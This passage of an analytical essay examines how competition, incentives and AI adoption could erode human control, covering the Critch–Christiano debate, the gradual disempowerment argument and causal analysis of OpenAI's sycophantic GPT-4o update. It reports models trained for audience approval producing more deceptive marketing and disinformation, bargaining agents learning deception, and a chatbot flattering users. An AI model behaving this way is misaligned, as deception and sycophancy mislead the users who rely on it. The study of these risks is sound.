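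The decisions may not be independent either. If copies of one model make all million decisions, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, the flaw will almost certainly affect none of them, but it could affect all of them at once.

Critch's worry about gradual loss better fits another interpretation, in which each decision removes 0.01% of the remaining alignment. Even then, the tiny final figure depends on the assumption that nothing restores the lost alignment. Suppose instead that a board review restores it completely.

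| Decisions between reviews | Alignment left just before a review |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

On these assumptions, a company that reviews its AI every 1,000 decisions can make a million decisions without alignment falling below 90%, while one that waits for 100,000 has almost no alignment left by each review. This makes Critch's argument more plausible than the original figure does, because competition affects how often boards hold reviews. But the argument still depends on an AI losing some alignment with every decision. Critch recognised that a well-aligned system might correct itself and so stop small losses from building up, but he doubted that this would work for more than a narrow range of systems.

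### How much caution costs

If caution is cheap, careful firms can survive competition. Christiano imagined an economy in which people reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one person reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. On a simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is even smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of

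10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so their share falls by only 31%. Christiano concluded that the pressure Critch described was too weak to matter, unless aligning individual systems turned out to be expensive.

The example treats caution as a kind of spending, but slow decisions can put a company at a much greater disadvantage. If a board takes a day to approve a deal that its rivals can close in a minute, the company may lose every deal. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the disagreement might be about how hard reviews are. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, the AI is probably only slightly misaligned, and checking it doesn't slow the company down much. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the work of training the AI, few companies will do it often.

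Critch answered that small advantages add up. A group within one country might favour speed over other values and make the country more productive. A rival country would then copy that group to avoid falling behind, even if the leaders of both countries disliked the result. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought governments would step in. A few powerful countries could force companies to slow down, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. The leaders of those countries would know about the danger if their AI advisers were honest.

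### An experiment with simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for American politicians and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the facts.

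For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose the message each character preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the characters thought of both messages. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check for misleading or harmful content.

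In the headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The table below uses only the second training method so that the figures are comparable. A model no better than its original version would win 50% of the time.

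| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Messages with a problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales rows show misrepresentation, and the other rows show disinformation. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is more serious, at about 31 more posts per thousand. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can sometimes win without becoming less accurate.

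The disinformation test flagged any number in a post that was not in the source article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. This factual error is harmful in a news report, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. The effect therefore depends partly on who is in the simulated audience.

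El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version. The 38 people whose answers they kept preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, which is close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will like. It doesn't show that training on real customers' choices would produce the same dishonesty, because real customers can look up a product, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, and leave that to later research.

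The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, the competing messages came from the same model, so a company with no rivals could use the same procedure to make its advertising more persuasive. The experiment tests selection by an audience, which is only one part of Critch's argument. No simulated company had to choose between careful reviews and keeping up with a rival.

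Other experiments give mixed support. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained bargaining agents to get the best deal for themselves, and found that they became more deceptive, even though nothing in the training rewarded deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed to win bids. Permission to deceive made GPT-5 and other models deceive more but did not help them win. A company has less reason to make false claims if its audience doesn't believe them.

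*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) observes that most research on dishonest sales agents either documents the problem or tries to change the model. It proposes changing the incentives instead, for example by penalising an agent's reputation on the marketplace where it sells. This resembles Critch's suggestion of changing the pressure on everyone rather than correcting one AI at a time.

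### A safety policy that depends on rivals

AI companies face a similar choice between caution and speed, and Anthropic's own documents describe how competition changed its policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safety measures that would keep the risks acceptably low. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

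Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, and that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far, and note that the old version included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same explanation.

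This is close to what Critch described, but competition was not the only cause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous enough to need stronger protections, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest protections, though it had introduced an earlier set by itself at reasonable cost. Anthropic was responding to competition that it expected, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet happened.

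A company that wanted to weaken its promises for other reasons could also blame its rivals. One way to test its explanation is to see what it does when competitive pressure eases. Anthropic has made some commitments that would allow such a test. If it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI, it has committed to delay its work as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such a case, it has committed to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

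These commitments describe a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. In the table of payoffs, a board gains by dropping its reviews even if its rival keeps them. Suppose dropping them alone were worth only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers would find out. Each board would then keep its reviews if it was confident that the other would too. A company in that position needs reliable evidence about its rivals more than punishment for breaking an agreement.

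The change to Anthropic's policy was not goal drift within the company, because its rules require the board to approve such changes. There could still be drift across the industry, as in the Price equation example, but one company's policy can't show that this has happened.

Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to pause training. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, revealed a training delay at the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that he had called in September for a slowdown in AI development.

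These pauses show that competition doesn't determine everything a company does. They are weaker evidence against Critch's argument, because a robust process can continue when one of its members pauses. It would be more informative to see whether rivals also pause, or whether the company that paused cuts its safety checks afterwards to catch up.

### Whether competition gives a system a goal

El and Zou took the name Moloch from an essay by Scott Alexander, who borrowed it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the poem, Moloch is a god who seems responsible for everything wrong with modern life. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) quotes Alexander's explanation that nobody believes in such a demon, and that picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to see how far it is from being one. Critch advises against treating competitive processes as agents because he thinks it would cause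 more confusion than it is worth.

One of Christiano's objections suggests how to test whether the production web as a whole has the goal of maximising production. If it did, its firms would do whatever increased their total output. They would share their discoveries freely, and a firm with a monopoly would charge the others no more than its costs. Competing firms would do neither, since a firm that gave away its discoveries would be at a disadvantage against one that sold them. Critch replied that highly automated firms might be good at making deals that benefit both sides. But firms that care only about their own profits would make those deals too, so such deals wouldn't show that the firms share a goal.

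Treating the web as one agent whose goal is production gives the wrong prediction whenever total output conflicts with a single firm's profit. By Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, the web is probably not a collective agent with that goal. It could still be an optimising system in Flint's sense, because if one firm stopped automating, others would take its customers and the economy would continue in the same direction.

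The direction in which competition pushes firms depends on what their customers, investors and regulators reward. Anthropic had hoped its first safety policy, in 2023, would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Competition could push firms towards more safety checks if customers preferred products that had passed them, or if insurers charged more for products that had not.

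Critch's argument holds even if the economy has no goal. Even with obedient AI, a board may gain by giving up some control when its rivals do, and Christiano's objections remove that incentive only if the AI can be trusted without reviews. How much control boards would give up depends on the costs, which researchers could study by comparing how often similar companies review their AI systems and how fast those companies grow. Regulation could also change the incentive. If a regulator required every chatbot company to spend two weeks testing each new version, the safety lead's two-week delay would no longer help a rival.

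## Economies, states and cultures that need people less

A rule that makes chatbot companies test each new version for two weeks helps only if a government is willing to enforce it. Governments have reasons to protect the people who use chatbots, because those people vote, pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that AI could weaken all of these reasons, and that elections might continue but matter less. Economies, states and cultures might then stop serving people even if each AI system did what its operator asked.

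### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, now serve people tolerably well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI can do that work and thinking, so the systems could come to need people much less.
4. Once they need people less, they can drift away from what people want.
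5. Drift in one system can spread to the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently. They call this gradual disempowerment, in contrast to stories in which an AI suddenly seizes control. People and institutions could bring it about by following their local incentives, even if no AI seeks power.

These premises don't by themselves imply a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change the rules, so depending on AI need not disempower anyone. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to get their influence back. Much of the dispute between Kulveit and his critics is about whether people would act before that point.

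### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from steering a system on purpose, for example by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the benefit people get because a system can't work without them, whether or not anyone tries to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

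Firms need workers and pay them wages, and they decide what to produce based on what workers buy. Suppose the people of a town can pay $3 million a year for food grown on nearby land, and a data centre company would pay $2 million a year for the same land, so the land is used for food. If AI then takes over much of the town's work and people can pay only $1.5 million, the landowner will earn more from the data centre. The market still gives the land to the highest bidder, as it did before, but food becomes scarcer even though nobody wanted that.

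States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led governments to build schools and extend political rights. They also argue that investment in education helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan roughly two generations later. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less to fear from unhappy citizens.

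In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems can write, pass on and read material themselves, so a harmful idea might no longer need thriving human followers. An early example is Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues accept.

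People could lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, competition will favour them anyway.

None of this requires goal drift in the strict sense. The landowner in the example rents to the highest bidder both before and after wages fall. A state that has always sought revenue and security might likewise neglect its citizens once it can get both elsewhere. In such cases the system becomes less aligned with people without changing its goal, because pursuing that goal no longer does them as much good.

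### Whether dependence protected people

Kulveit and colleagues don't say that today's systems are just or always satisfy people, and there is evidence that these systems often don't. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what different groups wanted. Most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups. They still got their way fairly often, because ordinary citizens and the rich frequently wanted the same thing.

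Slavery is a harder case for the second premise. Plantation owners depended completely on the work of the people they enslaved, but this gave those people neither wages nor rights. Being needed gives workers power only if they can withhold their work. Being needed may protect their survival better than their freedom, since an owner or dictator who needs workers usually needs them alive. One participant in an online debate about the paper similarly argued that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens.

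These examples weaken the claim that dependence keeps institutions on people's side. They also suggest that relying on votes alone is risky. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But if American majorities often lost to organised interests while the state still needed their work and taxes, they might lose more often to AI companies that supplied most of the state's revenue.

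### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend less than most on their citizens' work. In a rentier state, the government gets much of its income from selling oil or another resource, rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an example of what can happen when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics.

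The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Low taxes and heavy spending on security seemed to be among the reasons.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, some starting in the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. Comparing different countries at one time can mislead, since a badly run dictatorship may rely on oil because it has failed to build other industries. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the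 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. That timing fits the theory but leaves only a few decades of evidence for it.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Many of the countries that might soon earn a lot from taxing AI are also established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to them than Saudi Arabia. But Norway still relies on wage taxes and its citizens' work, so it can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither.

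*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, applies the same comparison to a government funded by taxes on AI. It says that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on schools, health care and public jobs for citizens. Most Saudis live fairly well but have little say in how their country is run. Their situation resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay comfortable. In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to meet their basic needs.

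Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and police. AI could reduce that need too, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger.

### Labour's falling share of income

If AI is making workers less necessary, their share of national income should fall. American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share.

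A second measure, which covers businesses outside farming, goes back to 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it stood at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest figure is 52.8%, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. At least nine points of the 13.4-point fall since 1960 came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so current AI can't have caused most of it.

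It may not have caused much of the rest either. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports a speech in November by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who said that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and might have added jobs. He also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Barr worried that a few AI companies could dominate their markets, which would also move income from workers to owners.

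Even a fall in the labour share that AI had clearly caused would test only the third premise. It wouldn't show whether institutions stop serving people, which is the fourth. People also receive some of the profits through shares and pensions. A better test would compare regions or industries that automated at different speeds, to see whether their governments and companies became less responsive to the people who lived and worked there. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some useful measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

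### Would owners and voters correct the drift?

The most detailed reply to the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI. He accepts that wages might disappear, but argues that the income from automated companies would go to their owners, who by default are people, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. If the townspeople in the example owned the data centre company, they could still afford food. Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects this process to concentrate power in a few hands, but he doesn't think it would disempower everyone.

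Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Davidson thought this was already true. Another participant answered that this dependence matters more to people who can't earn a wage, because a worker who loses her savings can still support herself, while a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to.

Kulveit also doubted that people who kept formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that English kings hadn't lost their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The reader thought this history looked more like a violent takeover, the kind of story that gradual disempowerment is meant to replace.

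Davidson's main argument is about the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI advisers were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Because the loss of control would be gradual, they would also have time to study it and respond.

This assumes that truthful advisers are available to buy and that leaders listen to them. The invented chatbot company shows how a market can favour advisers that flatter. When Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the argument, he considers that developers might stop offering truthful AI on subjects that made them look bad, and might end up deceiving themselves. He finds this coherent but not very likely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and employees would have strong reasons to want honest models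 for their own use.

Leaders who understood the danger might also accept it. Another reply to Davidson describes a hypothetical person who accepts wealth and power for a hundred years in exchange for letting their AI act without restriction afterwards. Rivals would then be under pressure to make similar deals to keep up.

Voters might object before leaders do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would not organise against their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI helped swing the American midterm elections in November 2026.

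So people do notice, but the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The voters of 2026 still did most of the country's work, so their protest can't show how much a government would listen to people whose work it no longer needed. Jedlička also objects that countries are unlikely to follow one path, because they differ in their labour laws, welfare systems and control over companies. This objection is harder to answer, though Kulveit and colleagues anticipate it by arguing that countries which limit AI to protect human influence may fall behind those that don't. Whether they would fall far enough behind to matter depends on how much the limits reduce efficiency, as it does for companies that keep their board reviews.

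### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. Kulveit rejects this claim under the common meaning of "aligned", which is roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of. He says the claim might be true if "aligned" meant that AI carried out the considered wishes of all humanity.

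Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly because an AI can be aligned with one party and not with another. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution rather than its current leaders. Officials would then approve decisions they hadn't really made. The systems could instead serve a president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight it. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' instructions. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

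Most people could lose their influence even without misaligned AI, if AI systems served their owners faithfully and most people owned very little. For owners and leaders to lose control too, something else would have to go wrong. For example, their AI might mislead them, or anyone who slowed down might lose out to competitors. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

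He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were trustworthy enough, people could set millions of copies to work on aligning its successors, and each generation would do the job better. If it weren't, it might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be AI that seeks power. But this process could also stall because the goal is hard to specify. Davidson concedes that even capable and willing AIs might struggle to work out what people would want after careful reflection.

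For someone with no shares and no political office, it may make little difference whether an elite or nobody is in control, but the remedy depends on which it is. Wider ownership and stronger courts would help if an elite is gaining power, but owning shares won't protect anyone if owners are losing control too.

### From one system to another

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. These connections might let a healthy system correct an unhealthy one, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

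A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Davidson suggests giving each person a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that the state wouldn't have to redistribute income every year. Citizens would still need courts willing to protect their investments.

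Davidson also asks why systems that start out serving people shouldn't keep one another doing so. The premises don't rule this out. The connections between systems can spread improvement as well as harm, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the problem begins in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites the influence of social media algorithms on elections and trust as proof that the process has already started. Experiments with feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram give only mixed support for this claim.

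### When people's shared goals change

The argument so far has been about whether institutions still provide what people want, with those wants taken as fixed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, people who get everything they ask for can still lose control if they lose the ability to choose their goals.

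Humanity has no equivalent of a company board that can set its goals. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity's broadest goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. For most of history, ideas competed through conversation, trade, newspapers and slow-moving institutions. Recommendation systems and language models now determine which ideas many people see. If these systems promote ideas for reasons unrelated to their merits, such as the clicks they attract, they can change what humanity as a whole wants.

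A small bias could have a large effect if nothing opposed it. Suppose the public is evenly divided between two views about how much power to give AI, and a filter raises the ratio of supporters to opponents by 2% each month. After five years the ratio is

1.02^60 ≈ 3.3

so about 77% of people hold the favoured view. But friends, schools and personal experience also shape opinion. If they undo a tenth of the accumulated shift each month, measured as the logarithm of the ratio, the split settles at about 55 to 45. The outcome therefore depends as much on how strongly people correct one another as on the size of the bias, and AI might weaken that correction if people discussed more things with chatbots and fewer with friends.

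A change in shared goals isn't necessarily bad. One reader of Davidson's essay points out that French aristocrats read Voltaire and other commoners who argued against aristocratic power, and that some were sincerely persuaded. The reader thinks these writers succeeded partly because they were right. AI systems that persuaded people to hand over some decisions might be right too. Chin and colleagues discuss people who want AI to succeed humanity. It would be hard to tell whether the spread of that view was drift or a change of mind.

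Humanity's goals also have no written baseline to compare them with, but researchers could work around this by varying the filter. Chin and colleagues mention ranking systems that promote posts which appeal to people on both sides of a dispute. If platforms used such a ranking in some randomly chosen regions and an ordinary one in others, researchers could see whether the same views spread under both. A view that spread only under the ordinary ranking would probably have done so because of the filter. Ideas travel between regions, so the experiment would tend to understate the filter's effect.

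### Must an economy or a state be an agent?

An economy seems to pass Flint's test for an optimising system. When frost destroys a coffee harvest, prices rise, growers elsewhere plant more, and coffee returns to the shops. The economy's target set is roughly the goods that buyers with money will pay for. This helps explain how it could stop providing for people without breaking down, since it would keep supplying buyers whether or not they were people. Like the production web, an economy is a poor candidate for a collective agent, because its firms guard discoveries that a single agent would share.

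A state is a better candidate for a group agent. It gathers information, sets budgets and acts on them, which is most of what List requires. Its laws and offices also outlast individual officials.

The five premises rely on neither result. They require only that institutions respond to incentives, and that those incentives now depend partly on needing people. The economic case requires only a landowner who rents to the highest bidder. Kulveit's answer to Davidson, who asks how the heads of powerful states could lose control, assumes more. Kulveit replies that a state or a large company is a "superagent", and that the person nominally in charge is often more its servant than its master. This is a claim about collective agency, so the earlier tests apply to it. If it is right, a state should return to its previous course after a new leader tries to change it, and its apparent goals should predict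 its behaviour better than its leaders' aims do. Elections regularly replace leaders while leaving most officials in place, so political scientists could begin to test this with existing records, before AI takes over more of the officials' work.

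## Tracing drift to its causes

Nobody could test what each law, official and voter contributes to a state's drift, and the causes are hard to separate even in something as small as a single chatbot update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised almost anything users told it, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed many of its employees, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the training, the ratings or the decision to release.

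### The GPT-4o update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. The head of ChatGPT recalled that the tracking was controversial at first because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure.

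Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to small groups of users. The winning version was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH combined several changes to training, including what OpenAI describes as better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The finished model did well on most of the company's usual tests, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

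The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to good numbers from users than to the unease of some experts.

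The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version.

This sequence and the reason for the release are well documented, and OpenAI has called the release the wrong decision. The source of the flattery is less certain. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made things worse. But it called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". The newspaper's later report is firmer. It says teams who examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts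 reports an experiment in which engineers trained the same model without the thumbs signal.

The restored version makes the cause harder to identify. OpenAI described it as more balanced and did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the reporters say that these included the restored version. So undoing the April changes removed only part of the flattery, and the rest must have had earlier causes that neither account examines.

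OpenAI may have had the same goal in April as before and just got better at winning users' approval. Either way, preventing a repeat requires knowing what each part of the system contributed.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A simple test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the result would have happened without it. OpenAI's decision to release HH passes, because the public would never have used HH if managers had held it back. The thumbs signal passes only if HH would have been less flattering without it.

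The test fails when something else was ready to produce the same result. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, and by the but-for test her throw didn't break it. The chatbot company could easily face the same problem. Suppose two of this month's versions are equally flattering, and the managers release the one with slightly better ratings. If that version hadn't existed, they would have released the other, and users would have got just as much flattery.

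Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator change other facts before applying it. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw counts as a cause. The same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause, so the definition has to limit which facts the investigator can change. Halpern's 2015 version only lets the investigator hold other facts as they really were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw wasn't a cause, because without it the bottle still breaks, whichever facts stay fixed. In the company's case, the second flattering version never reached the public. If that stays fixed and the first version hadn't existed, users would have escaped the flattery, so the first version caused it.

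Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. Which events count as causes also depends on how the investigator describes the situation. If the description records who threw but not whose rock hit, it gives no basis for treating Suzy's throw differently from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the description as an advantage, because it leads people to argue about which description of the world is better, as lawyers already do.

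### How much each part contributed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could matter. The general formula is

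degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the result depend on that part. Each of the eleven voters therefore has a degree of 1/6. Blame is a separate measure, because it also depends on what each party knew.

Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1, as shares would. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. The first voter's degree is 1. The second's is 1/2, because the three votes would be decisive if the first voter split the eight evenly. If the rules forbid splitting, the second voter can never affect the result and has no responsibility.

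To compare the methods, suppose someone could rerun two years at the chatbot company with any combination of three parts. A is an agreeable starting model instead of a blunt one. B is choosing versions by ratings instead of by the counsellors' judgement. C is pressure to release every month instead of when a version is ready. A change of goal is hard to measure directly, so drift here means the rise, in percentage points, in how often the chatbot sides with a user who is in the wrong.

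| Parts present | Drift |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 0 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

All three parts were present in the real history, and drift was 12 points. Chockler and Halpern's measure applies only to an outcome that either happened or didn't, so someone has to choose how much drift counts as the outcome.

| Outcome to explain | A | B | C |
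|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of at least 2 points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift of at least 3 points | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Drift of at least 6 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift of at least 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Release pressure is fully responsible for drift of at least 10 points but not at all responsible for drift of at least 6, even though both rows cover the same two years. Together, the agreeable model and the ratings were enough to push drift past 6 points without release pressure, and pressure could not have replaced either of them.

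Measuring the amount of drift avoids this problem, but the effects of the separate parts may not add up to the total. If the investigator removes one part at a time from the full company, drift falls by 8 points without A, by 12 without B and by 4 without C. These but-for effects add up to 24 points, twice the drift that happened. If the investigator instead adds each part alone to a company that has none of them, the effects are 0, 2 and 0, for a total of 2. OpenAI used a similar method when it checked each change before combining them. In the invented company, such checks would have found a sixth of the eventual drift.

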